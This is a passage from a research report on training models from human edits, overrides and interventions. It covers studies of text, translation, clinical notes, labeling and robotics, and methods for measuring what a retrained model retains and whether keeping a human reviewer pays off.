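|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as targets | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training the model to copy partial edits barely improved its summaries, as the theory predicts. Training on preferences worked better there, but it made the model worse when the summaries had been thoroughly edited. Models trained on preferences also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition. Combining the two methods worked very well for summaries but gave no benefit for emails with partial edits. The scores measure the model's drafts before editing, so the gains are in the model itself, though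 they were shown only with simulated users.

### Training on edits by people

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes human edits to language models' answers. One group of annotators commented on the answers, and a separate group edited 14,461 of the answers to follow those comments. Wang and colleagues used the data to train one model that comments on a draft and another that edits it, so no person is needed after training.

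The first version of the editing model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments described clear problems. Human editors leave most of a text alone, so a model trained to copy their edits can get most words right by repeating the draft. Wang and colleagues fixed this with preference training, in which a good edit counted as better than no edit.

They measured the results on Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests on which an automatic judge compares models' answers. They also trained models to write improved answers without the commenting and editing steps.

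| Model | Alone | With the commenting and editing models | Alone, after training on improved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 85.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 |

The last column shows how a model scores without the editors or the models trained to do their job, but it overstates what the edits contributed. The improved answers started as drafts by Nemotron, the stronger of the two models, so much of Llama 3.3's 26-point gain probably came from imitating Nemotron. Nemotron itself gained 3.4 points, but even that isn't clearly due to the edits, because a separate reward model had picked the best of several edited answers for training. Nemotron scored 88.5 when Wang and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 16 unedited drafts. Training Nemotron on those picks would have shown how much the edits added.

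The comments may matter as much as the edits. An editing model trained with them scored 86.4 on Arena Hard, while one trained without them scored 84.5, slightly below Nemotron alone. But the model trained without comments did better on a benchmark of easier requests, and the margins of error are about 1.5 points either way. Comments explaining a change may help mainly when a draft's faults aren't obvious.

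### Edits of an older model's drafts

Companies replace their models faster than people can edit the new models' output. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, where translators had corrected the output of older translation systems. A newer model's translations were already better than the corrected ones in most respects, but worse in a few, such as following the company's style guide.

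Translators who correct a draft keep much of its wording. Among about 24,000 English-to-Hindi translations, 55% of the edited versions were closer to the old system's draft than to the new model's translation, and 24% were closer to the new model's. A model trained to reproduce the edits therefore also learns some of the old system's phrasing.

Dhaipule and colleagues trained the new model on the old edits in several ways. They scored the results with BLEU, which here measured how much their wording overlapped with the edited versions. They also had a language model run seven quality checks on the results without using the edited versions.

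| Training method | Change in BLEU | Change in share passing all seven checks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the edits | +8.4 | +1.8 points |
| DPO | +1.7 | −0.4 points |
| StalePO | −1.0 | +14.9 points |

Learning to copy the edits made the model's translations more similar to the edits but hardly better, so anyone who looked only at BLEU would have picked the wrong method.

StalePO, their own method, uses the difference between the draft and the edit without copying either. It lowers the probability of both, but lowers the draft's more. One penalty applies if the model's own original translation becomes less likely, and another limits how far the probabilities can drift at each word. Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found that the share passing all seven checks had risen by 13.8 percentage points, close to the automatic result. Most of the gain was in style and fluency, while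 accuracy fell somewhat because the model sometimes left words untranslated or simplified too much.

Dhaipule and colleagues caution that this method is a poor choice when the edits are better than the model's output in every respect, because then the edits are worth copying. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) got their best translations by training on edits first as targets and then as preferences. So engineers should have someone compare the edits with the current model's output before choosing a method.

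### Edits the model has no basis for

Clinicians edit AI-written notes every day, and these edits could serve as training data, but they often add information the model did not have. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 patient visits recorded with a commercial note-writing product and estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's inputs did not support. The clinician might have examined the patient without describing the findings aloud, or spoken to a colleague afterward. A model that learns to write such details without having the information will make them up.

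The real edits are private, so Jeong and colleagues tested this on hospital discharge summaries from a public dataset. Three small language models wrote drafts, and a larger one, GPT-5.5, edited each draft to match the summary the patient's clinician had written. After the small models trained on these edits, their summaries covered more of what clinicians considered important. For one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, a score for overlap in medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, but the model's score for accuracy against the patient's records fell from 3.4 to 1.9 on a five-point scale.

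Jeong and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to filter the edits. It split each edited summary into separate changes, checked each change against the patient's earlier notes, and undid those the notes didn't support. Models trained on the remaining edits kept most of the improvement in coverage and lost little or no accuracy. Clinical reviewers compared summaries for ten patients. For eight patients, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. For nine, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the untrained model's.

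The filter agreed with clinicians about 78% of the time on whether an edit had support, and some supporting notes may be missing from the dataset. It also recovers only part of what clinicians contribute, so someone still has to add the unsupported details to each new note unless the hospital finds a way to record them.

Other edits are made for good reasons that apply only in one place. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) watched nine eye doctors in India answer patients' questions about cataract surgery, and found that much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. A model for that hospital should learn those edits, but a model for every hospital probably shouldn't. Jeong and colleagues tried to filter out edits that reflected personal preference, but their filter matched expert opinion on only 13 of 25 edits, and filtering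 reduced the gains of two of the three models.

### Choosing what to ask for

A person who reviews a model's output can reject it, mark the error, correct the error or write a new version. More detailed feedback takes longer, so it should improve the model more. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, tested this with 136 people, who each spent up to 30 minutes checking written descriptions of short videos using one of four methods.

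Answering yes or no was fastest, followed by marking the wrong words. Replacing the wrong words and writing freely took longest. Free text scored highest for quality overall, partly because people could earn extra credit by adding correct details. But in the last quarter of the session, people wrote faster and less carefully, and the quality of free text fell below that of marking or replacing words.

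Shahriari and colleagues then trained two vision-language models to judge whether a description matched its video. They also used another language model to turn the simpler kinds of feedback into full sentences.

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, rewritten feedback | Video-LLaVA, rewritten feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | – | – |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% | 78% | 26% |
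| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% | 85% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% | – | – |

Rewriting helped when the person had supplied the right words. When the person had only said "no" or marked an error without giving a reason, the language model had to guess what was wrong, and it often invented something.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence about transfer because there were only ten test videos and the prompt format includes the user's feedback on the video being tested. A model could therefore score well by reading "They answered: NO" and answering no. The experiment compares how useful each kind of feedback is to a model that has it in its prompt, but doesn't show what the model learned for videos that nobody has reviewed. Neither problem affects the finding about fatigue, which suggests asking for free text only in short sessions.

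When the output is a number, people may find it easier to say which of two predictions is closer than to supply the right value. Cao and Bayati (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, work out when comparisons are a better use of people's time than labels. Comparisons help more when labels are noisy and people choose correctly between the two predictions. In a test of predicting the success of crowdfunding projects, spending part of a fixed budget on comparisons improved accuracy when labels were scarce, but not when they were plentiful. The comparisons in that test came from simulated evaluators and language models.

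### Labels that start as a machine's guess

To save time, companies often have a model label data first and ask people to fix its mistakes. People miss many of a model's errors, as earlier sections described, and the missed errors become part of the data engineers use to train and test the next model.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 images and gets 800 right. Reviewers fix 120 of the 200 errors and miss 80, so 92% of the final labels are correct. If engineers test the model against these labels, it matches 880 of them and appears to be 88% accurate, though its true accuracy is 80%. Now suppose other people label the images from scratch and also make 80 mistakes, but theirs are unrelated to the model's. These labels are just as accurate overall, but the model matches only about 736 of them and appears to be about 74% accurate.

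The same difference affects training. Unrelated mistakes vary, so they partly cancel out in a large dataset. The model already makes the 80 missed errors, so training on them reinforces them. If reviewers rarely notice errors of this kind, collecting more labels in the same way won't help.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, found that when people marked the grammatical structure of sentences by editing a program's output, their annotations were of lower quality than those made from scratch. Measuring such programs against the edited annotations also overstated how well the programs performed.

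Language models have the same effect on more subjective labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in quotations from community discussions, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Those who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the overall mix of labels. When the researchers treated the assisted labels as correct, the language models scored significantly higher than they did against labels made without help. People also took longer with suggestions (66 to 91 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 without them in the main dataset), though they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. The assisted labels aren't necessarily worse, because some of these quotations have several reasonable labels, but they can't serve as an independent test of the model that suggested them.

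Small changes to the correction procedure affect which errors remain. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), some annotators had to supply the right answer whenever they marked a machine's label as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Those who had to supply the answer left more errors in place but also changed fewer correct labels, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%.

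Two recent studies measured the effect on a trained model. *Taurus* (2026) tested a system in which AI drafts and reviews outlines of organs on CT scans. Models trained on these labels did much worse than models trained on human labels. The review step improved the trained models on one dataset but not on another, where some drafts had the wrong orientation and the reviewer had no editing command to fix this.

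The other study, *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), shows that reviewing can still be well worth doing. On photos of discarded data-center equipment, a model fine-tuned on human labels was 6.2 percentage points more accurate than one fine-tuned on a model's labels for the same images. The people had seen a model's suggestions, so their labels may contain some of its errors. The test used labels from the same process, which could have inflated the difference. Companies that can't afford to label all their data without a model's suggestions could still label the test set that way, because errors that make a model look more accurate do the most harm there.

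### Overrides of forecasts and orders

Companies that override forecasts can later check actual sales or delivery times to see whether the person or the model was right, an advantage over companies that edit documents. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) reviews several such cases. In a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), merchants at a retailer could change the recommendations of a data-driven planning system. Their overrides lowered profit overall but raised it for growth-stage products, which had little sales history.

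A model trained on all those overrides would probably get worse, even though some of them were valuable. Training only on the overrides for growing products might help, if the merchants were relying on something the model could also observe. But the merchants' advantage on any one product may fade as its sales history accumulates.

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical account that fits this pattern. They consider a manager who doesn't replace the algorithm's decision $X_a$ but caps it at a limit $X_h$, so the final decision is

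$$\hat X = \min\{X_a, X_h\}.$$

For example, the manager of a gas station might refuse to charge more than \$5.00 a gallon because the station around the corner charges \$4.80. If the pricing algorithm approaches the best decision as it gets more data, and the manager's rule doesn't improve, the cap eventually stops helping. It can keep helping if the algorithm doesn't know the competitor's price, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted records. A cap like this is one of the easiest corrections to keep because a company can write it into its software once, though it will need updating when the competitor changes its price.

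Another approach uses the person's judgment as an input to the algorithm. Chen and colleagues describe work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) on predicting how long surgeries will take. The algorithm predicted better when people said how much to adjust for information it didn't have than when they gave their own forecasts. Even people who forecast less accurately than the algorithm could improve its predictions this way.

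A forecast mixes what only the person knows with the person's reading of facts that the algorithm already has, and people don't read those facts the same way every time. Suppose facts known only to the surgeon typically move the length of an operation by $s = 20$ minutes in either direction. If an algorithm gets a signal about this shift with a typical error of $n$ minutes, its remaining uncertainty is

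$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 n^2}{s^2+n^2}},$$

assuming bell-shaped and unrelated errors. A surgeon who estimates the shift directly might be off by 10 minutes, which leaves an uncertainty of about 9 minutes. A surgeon who forecasts the whole operation might add another 20 minutes of error from weighing the recorded facts inconsistently. The total error is then about 22 minutes, and the remaining uncertainty about 15. A surgeon who always weighed the recorded facts in the same way would be equally useful with either question, because the algorithm could learn that pattern and subtract it.

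This method improves the decision, but the surgeon still has to supply an adjustment for every operation. The adjustments record the surgeon's private information more cleanly than overrides do, and if they often have the same cause, the hospital can start recording that cause.

Alibaba's new packing algorithm, described at the start of this report, predicts packers' overrides, whether or not the packers are right. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box was 29.5% under the old algorithm and 23.8% under the new one. Average packing time for these packages was 4.5% lower under the new algorithm.

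The time saved is a real improvement, measured independently of whether packers agreed with the instructions. But it came from fitting the algorithm to the people who use it, and could disappear if robots did the packing. Packers had kept the old algorithm's box for about 70% of the targeted packages, so a full evaluation would also count any larger boxes that the new algorithm used unnecessarily.

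### When a model of a person beats the person

Dawes's 1979 review, discussed in the first section, includes two early studies of bootstrapping, in which a formula fitted to a person's judgments replaces the person. Goldberg (1970) used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test. Dawes (1971) used an admissions committee's ratings of applicants to a graduate program and compared them with faculty's later ratings of the students. The table gives the correlation of each prediction with the outcome.

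| Prediction | Patients' diagnoses | Students' later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People's own judgments | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Formula fitted to those judgments | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Formula with random weights | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The fitted formula did better than the people in both studies. So did formulas with random weights of the right sign, which also beat the fitted formula by a wide margin in the admissions study. The weights people gave each fact therefore contributed little. Choosing sensible facts and adding them up the same way every time helped more.

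A short calculation shows when bootstrapping works. Split a person's judgments into the part that the formula reproduces and a leftover part. Let $R$ be the correlation between the formula and the judgments, $r_M$ the formula's correlation with the outcome, and $r_Z$ the leftover's. The person's own correlation with the outcome is then

$$r_J = R\,r_M + \sqrt{1-R^2}\;r_Z,$$

so the formula beats the person when

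$$r_Z < r_M\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{1+R}}.$$

Suppose $R = 0.8$ and $r_M = 0.5$, so the threshold for $r_Z$ is about 0.17. If the leftover is pure inconsistency, $r_Z$ is 0. The person then scores 0.40 and the formula 0.50, so dropping the leftover improves accuracy. If the person also uses private information and $r_Z$ is 0.3, the person scores 0.58, and a company that switched to the formula would lose that information.

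The formula can outperform the person and still omit useful information. If $r_Z$ is 0.1, the person scores 0.46, below the formula's 0.50, but the best combination of the formula and the leftover scores 0.51. That improvement is small, but it could matter in a business that makes thousands of forecasts a day.

The leftover can also contain skill, such as knowing that two symptoms are dangerous only in combination, which a simple weighted sum can't express. A more flexible model could learn this from enough judgments, but it couldn't learn a fact missing from its inputs. Before replacing a person with a model of their judgments, a company can check whether adding the leftover to the model's inputs improves its predictions of outcomes on new cases. If it does, the company should first find out what the person was using.

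## Measuring what the model keeps when the person is gone

Corrections have improved a model only if it does better with nobody there to correct it. Testing this requires two runs without the person, two with the person, and at least one control model trained on something other than corrections. Few of the studies described so far made all of these measurements.

### The procedure

1. Set aside test cases before the correcting begins. Choose them at random from the cases the model will meet in use, get outcome labels from someone other than the corrector, and keep the cases out of all training data. For a robot, a test case is a fixed starting arrangement of the objects.
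2. Run the original model and the retrained model on these cases without the person.
3. Run both models with the person, and keep these corrections out of the training data too. People remember answers, so nobody should see the same case twice. Each person can take half of the cases with one model and half with the other.
4. Train control models on the same amount of other data, starting from the same original model, and run them without the person.

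Chance affects training, so two models trained on identical data can differ. A team that can afford it should train each version several times.

### What the controls rule out

Retraining gives a model more data and more training time as well as corrections. Any of these could explain an improvement, so each control rules out one explanation other than the corrections.

| Control trained on the same amount of | Rival explanation it removes |
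|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | Any further examples from a skilled person would have helped as much |
| The model's own successful runs | The model only needed more practice at what it could already do |
| Outcome labels for the corrected cases | The right answers were enough, and the person's changes added nothing to them |

A model can learn well from its own successful runs. Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, had software pick the most promising of several movements that a robot's policy proposed, and kept the runs that succeeded. They fine-tuned the policy on 20, 30, 50 or 100 of these runs, or on the same number of human demonstrations. On four real tasks, with 20 trials per policy, the two kinds of data worked about equally well. When the task was putting a carrot on a plate, for example, the robot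 succeeded in 14 trials after training on 50 of its own runs and in 13 after training on 50 human demonstrations.

*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports a larger test, on 50 simulated tasks with ten trials each. Policies trained on 30 runs per task succeeded 55.4% of the time when the runs came from the robot system and 55.8% when they came from experts. In both studies an extra component helped produce the robot's runs, so those runs were probably better than what the policy could do alone. Neither study tested corrections, but the results show why a team that adds 50 corrected runs and sees an improvement can't assume the corrections caused it.

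In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two operators supervised twelve robots. The researchers trained one policy on the operators' corrections and another on the same corrections plus useful stretches of the robots' own runs. Corrections alone raised the success rate by 10 to 15 percentage points per round, while the combination raised it by 15 to 45. The researchers didn't train a policy on the robots' own runs without the new corrections, so it's unclear how much of the larger gain depended on those corrections.

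Researchers can compare corrections with full demonstrations using equal numbers of examples or equal staff time. Comparing equal numbers of examples shows which kind of data improves the model more. A manager with a fixed budget needs the comparison at equal staff time, which may give a different result if a correction takes ten seconds and a full demonstration takes a minute.

### A worked example

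The following numbers are invented. The control model learned from outcome labels for the same cases the person corrected, but not from the corrections.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Original model alone | 70% |
| Original model with the person | 82% |
| Retrained model alone | 76% |
| Retrained model with the person | 84% |
| Control model alone | 75% |

The retained share is (76 − 70)/(82 − 70), or 50%, so the retrained model alone delivers half of the improvement that the person used to provide. This doesn't mean the model has learned half of what the person knows, because the retained share compares totals, and some of the errors the model now avoids may be ones the person never caught.

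The control model gained 5 points without any corrections. Only 1 of the retrained model's 6 points is therefore owed to the corrections themselves, which is a twelfth of the person's original gain. If a company gets outcome labels anyway, as a retailer does when it sees its sales, it has little reason to collect corrections for training. If labels are expensive, corrections may still be a cheaper way to get most of the same improvement. (A further model trained on both would show whether the corrections add anything once the labels are in use.)

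The person's contribution has fallen from 12 points to 8, so the retrained model has partly replaced the person. But removing the person now would still lower accuracy from 84% to 76%. The company has to run the retrained model with the person to find that 8-point figure, because someone who knew only the retained share might have guessed 6. That run also shows that retraining raises accuracy by 2 points, from 82% to 84%, if the company keeps the person.

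A corrector's contribution can also grow. *CARE* (2026) reports the same four measurements for robot policies, with an automatic corrector in place of a person. One policy succeeded 31.6% of the time alone and 35.8% with the corrector. After training on examples of corrective movements, it succeeded 40.8% of the time alone and 54.8% with the corrector. The corrector's contribution therefore rose from 4.2 points to 14.0. Software generated the training examples, so this isn't a test of learning from a person, but it shows that a team can't calculate the success rate with the corrector after training from the other three measurements.

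### How uncertain the figures are

The retrained model's one-point lead over the control could easily be chance. Suppose that in 1,000 test cases, only the retrained model is right on 40 and only the control is right on 30. The difference is 1 point, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 2,700 cases.

The retained share is less certain still, because it divides one uncertain difference by another. Suppose the person fixes 15% of cases and spoils 3%, while the retrained model fixes 10% and spoils 4%. Suppose the person also fixes half of the cases the model fixes, and the two spoil different cases. The 95% interval for the retained share then runs from about 32% to 71% with 1,000 test cases, and from 8% to 105% with 200, which is too wide to be useful.

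The ratio becomes especially unstable when the person adds little. In *CARE*, the policy's gain from training is 219% of its gain from the corrector. For a second policy, which gained 9.0 points from training and 2.0 from the corrector, the ratio is 450%. Both percentages are high mostly because the corrector added little at first.

Zhai and colleagues report a similar ratio. They divide the gain from training on both corrections and the robots' own runs by the gain from training on corrections alone. The ratio reached 3.0 for loading a laboratory device, where the gains were 45 and 15 points. All of their success rates are multiples of 5 points, which is consistent with 20 trials per policy. If that was the number, one more success for the policy trained on corrections alone would have lowered the ratio to 2.25, and one fewer would have raised it to 4.5. It is safer to report the two gains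 separately, each with its margin of error, and to add the ratio only when the gain in the denominator is several times its margin.

### The person changes too

People have to learn where a new model fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which online workers decided 150 times whether to accept an AI's recommendation or pay to work out the answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, so they had to learn which objects the AI got wrong. Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the update only removed errors, but if it also introduced new ones, they did worse than with no update because they kept trusting the AI on objects it used to get right.

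Ordinary retraining often introduces new errors. When Bansal and colleagues increased the training set from 200 examples to 5,000, every model became more accurate overall, but one that predicted deaths in hospital kept only 40% of its earlier correct answers. Testing a person with the retrained model on the first day may therefore understate what the two can do after some practice.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) likewise describes how people carry expectations from one task with an AI into the next. Their skill can also change. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), annotators worked with an AI for two to three weeks, and novices who had used a "restrained" AI (one that made few suggestions) were much slower afterward. If a person adds 12 points in January and 8 in June, the model may have improved or the person may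 have got worse. Testing the January and June models in the same period, with people randomly assigned to each, separates the two explanations.

### Two robot studies

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, compared ways of training on the same interventions. Operators supervised simulated robots for 50 runs per task and took over when something went wrong. One method trained the policy to copy these runs and the original demonstrations. The researchers' own method treated the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and the other steps as desirable, and penalized the policy for drifting too far from its earlier version. They then tested each policy without a person in 50 trials per task.

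| Policy and task | Before training | Copying | Preference method |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, making coffee | 68% | 64% | 76% |
| π0-FAST, stacking three blocks | 64% | 66% | 74% |
| OpenVLA, average of four tasks | 40.5% | 39.0% | 48.0% |

On the coffee task, the drop from 68% to 64% is a difference of only two trials, and the 12-point gap between the two methods is also within the margin of error. Pooling all six combinations of policy and task gives better evidence. The preference method averaged 57.0%, copying 47.7% and the untrained policies 49.0%, so the preference method led copying by 9.3 points, give or take 7.6.

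Because both methods used the same interventions, this comparison isolates the training method. It shows that a policy can fail to improve even when its corrections contain something useful, so a retained share near zero may be due to the training. It doesn't show that interventions are better than other data. Xia and colleagues also found that their method did better than copying an equal number of expert demonstrations, but that comparison changes both the data and the method.

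*AutoIntervene* controls more directly for the added data. Its software compares what a two-armed robot sees and plans to do with earlier successful runs. When the plan stops resembling those runs, the software hands control to an operator, and it returns control to the robot once the robot's plans fit again. For each of seven real tasks, the researchers trained a policy on 30 demonstrations, then retrained it in two rounds, each time adding the interventions from five successful runs. For comparison, they trained other policies on interventions where the operator decided when to take over, or on ten additional full demonstrations. They tested each policy in 25 runs per task without an operator.

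| Training data | Average success | Added operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| With ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| With interventions timed by the operator | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| With interventions timed by the software | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

The software-timed interventions raised success by 49.1 points. More demonstrations would have raised it by about 25, so the interventions added 24 points beyond that, with a margin of error of about 9. They also took only about a quarter as much added operator time, although these figures leave out the time an operator spends standing by.

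The comparison with full demonstrations rules out that any additional human data would have worked as well, but it doesn't show which feature of the interventions made the difference. The demonstrations began from ordinary starting positions, while the interventions began where the robot was failing, and the second round of interventions targeted the failures of an already improved policy. The two intervention arms differ only in who decided when to switch control, so the 11-point gap between them is evidence that the software's timing helped. No policy was trained on the robot's own successful runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would have worked as well.

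The result also depends on how many rounds of interventions the researchers run. On two longer tasks, the policies trained on demonstrations led after one round, 52% to 44% on the first task and 28% to 20% on the second. After three rounds they trailed, 52% to 88% and 28% to 48%. A team should therefore decide how many rounds to run before it sees any results.

Neither study measured how often the robot succeeded on the test runs with a person's help, so neither gives a retained share.

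### Tests that flatter the model

Several common shortcuts distort the result, and the ones below all make transfer look larger than it is.

| Problem | Apparent transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The corrector chooses the test cases | Too high | They resemble the cases in the training data |
| The corrector gives the scores | Too high | Agreement with the corrector counts as accuracy |
| Gains are confined to corrected cases | Too high | The test repeats those cases |
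| The model gets worse elsewhere | Too high | The test leaves out what got worse |
| The team counts interventions, and supervisors are tired or trusting | Too high | Missed errors count as successes |

A model can appear to improve without any training if the test consists of cases that the original model got wrong. Suppose a robot succeeds 70% of the time from any starting position. A supervisor collects the positions from which it failed and tests it on them again after retraining. Even if the retraining did nothing, the robot will succeed from about 70% of them. Running the original model again from the same positions would show that it does about as well.

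Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, measured how well people judge the effect of their own feedback. They had 280 people correct a software agent in a simple grid game. After each of five rounds, the system switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections so far. In the group that had to accept every update, the new policy outperformed the old one in 74% of comparisons on the board the person had corrected, but in only 65% when the researchers averaged over 18 boards.

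Other participants could reject an update after watching the old and new policies side by side. When the update had made the agent worse overall, those who watched on the board they had corrected chose the better policy only 42% of the time, compared with 73% for those who watched on a board where the two policies' scores differed most. A team that wants the corrector's opinion can show them a board of the second kind, but it still needs a score from someone else.

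Xia and colleagues trained policies on interventions made under changed conditions, such as a gray background or wooden blocks, and tested them under both the new and old conditions. With copying, average success rose slightly under the new conditions, from 21.3% to 22.7%, but fell under the old ones, from 39.3% to 30.7%. Testing only the new conditions would have shown just the small gain. With the preference method, both averages rose.

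Some losses don't affect the success rate. In three of the four tasks Zhai and colleagues studied, the first round of training made the robot succeed more often but take longer, because it had learned to recover from mistakes it still made. Its success rate at putting a beaker in a refrigerator rose from 20% to 45%, while the average time rose from 72 to 85 seconds.

### Fewer interventions may mean less attention

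Testing a robot without a supervisor can be expensive or dangerous, so teams often track how frequently people intervene. *ALOE* (2026) describes interventions becoming rarer as the policy improves, and Xia and colleagues report a falling intervention rate alongside rising success. A falling rate is a reasonable sign of progress when separate tests also show improvement. By itself, it could mean either that the model errs less often or that the person notices fewer of its errors.

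Suppose a robot would fail in 30 of every 100 runs without help, and an attentive supervisor prevents 80% of those failures. The supervisor then intervenes 24 times, and 6 runs fail. If the supervisor grows tired and prevents only half, interventions fall to 15 and failures rise to 15. If instead the robot improved, so that it would fail in only 24 runs without help, and the supervisor still prevented 80% of failures, interventions would fall only to about 19. Judged by interventions alone, the robot would seem to improve more when the supervisor tires than when it actually improves.

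Trust has a similar effect, and may explain why the radiologists described earlier rejected fewer of an AI's findings as they got used to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, but the company also takes the figure as a sign that approval can become a habit. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and give it more freedom as they gain experience. So the number of approvals can fall while the model stays the same.

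The count can also err in the other direction, when people take over for reasons unrelated to safety. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. The latest reports cover more than 9 million miles, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026). TTNews' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes a draft of new rules that replaced these annual reports with reports of specific incidents. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* notes that stakeholders wanted to count relevant system failures instead, partly to avoid reporting routine takeovers. The state approved its new rules in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*,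 2026).

When testing the model without the person is too dangerous, a team can estimate how many errors supervisors miss. A second person reviews recordings of randomly chosen runs in which nobody intervened and counts the errors, without knowing which version of the model was in control. Adding these to the errors that prompted interventions gives an error rate that depends much less on how alert the supervisor was.

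## Deciding whether to keep the person

Once a team has measured what the person adds, it can let the model decide alone, have the person review every case, send them only some cases, or automate the decisions and pay the person mainly to produce training data. The choice depends on how many errors the person prevents, how much harm an error does, and what the person's time costs.

### Comparing the costs

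In the previous section's invented example, the retrained model was right 76% of the time alone and 84% with the person. Suppose an error costs $50 and a review costs $5. For 1,000 cases, the comparison could look like this:

| Arrangement | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 240 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Person reviews everything | 160 | $8,000 | $5,000 | $13,000 |
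| Person reviews 300 well-chosen cases | 180 | $9,000 | $1,500 | $10,500 |
| Person reviews 300 random cases | 216 | $10,800 | $1,500 | $12,300 |

Reviewing every case gives the fewest errors and the highest total cost. At these prices, reviews pay for themselves only if they prevent more than one error per ten cases, and the person prevents an average of 0.8 per ten when reviewing everything. The third row assumes a router that finds most of the cases where the person helps, which is optimistic because routers based on confidence alone did poorly in the experiments described earlier. The 300 reviews would have to prevent more than 30 errors to make the total cost lower than with automation alone.

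The fourth arrangement might have the person correct 100 random cases in every 1,000. That costs $500 and prevents about 8 errors, worth $400, so the company loses $100 per batch. After ten batches it has lost $1,000 and collected 1,000 corrections. If retraining on them prevents 10 more errors per 1,000 cases than retraining without them, the company recovers the money within two batches.

The cost of a review also includes delay. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, consider a language model that can pass questions to experts who are always right but have limited time. Each question passed on lengthens the queue. If $c_e$ is the cost of an error and $M$ is the full cost of one more referral, including later delays, the system should refer a question when

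$$P(\text{model is right}) < 1 - \frac{M}{c_e}.$$

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $50, the threshold is 90%. If the queue is so long that another referral adds $10 in delay costs, the threshold drops to 70%.

When the person would decide with the model's advice, the comparison also depends on how well they tell good advice from bad. Let $p_A$ and $p_H$ be the accuracy of the AI and the person alone. Let $g$ be the chance that a person who is wrong switches to correct advice, and $b$ the chance that a person who is right switches to wrong advice. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, show that automation is more accurate than a person with advice when

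$$\frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_H/(1-p_H)} > \frac{1-b}{1-g},$$

and that advice helps the person at all when the left side is greater than $b/g$. The formula treats the two parties' errors as unrelated. The 46 physicians described earlier, who answered clinical questions with a language model, were right 70.8% of the time alone, with $g$ about 0.64 and $b$ about 0.35. For physicians like them, advice helps if the model is more than about 57% accurate, and automation is more accurate once the model passes about 82%.

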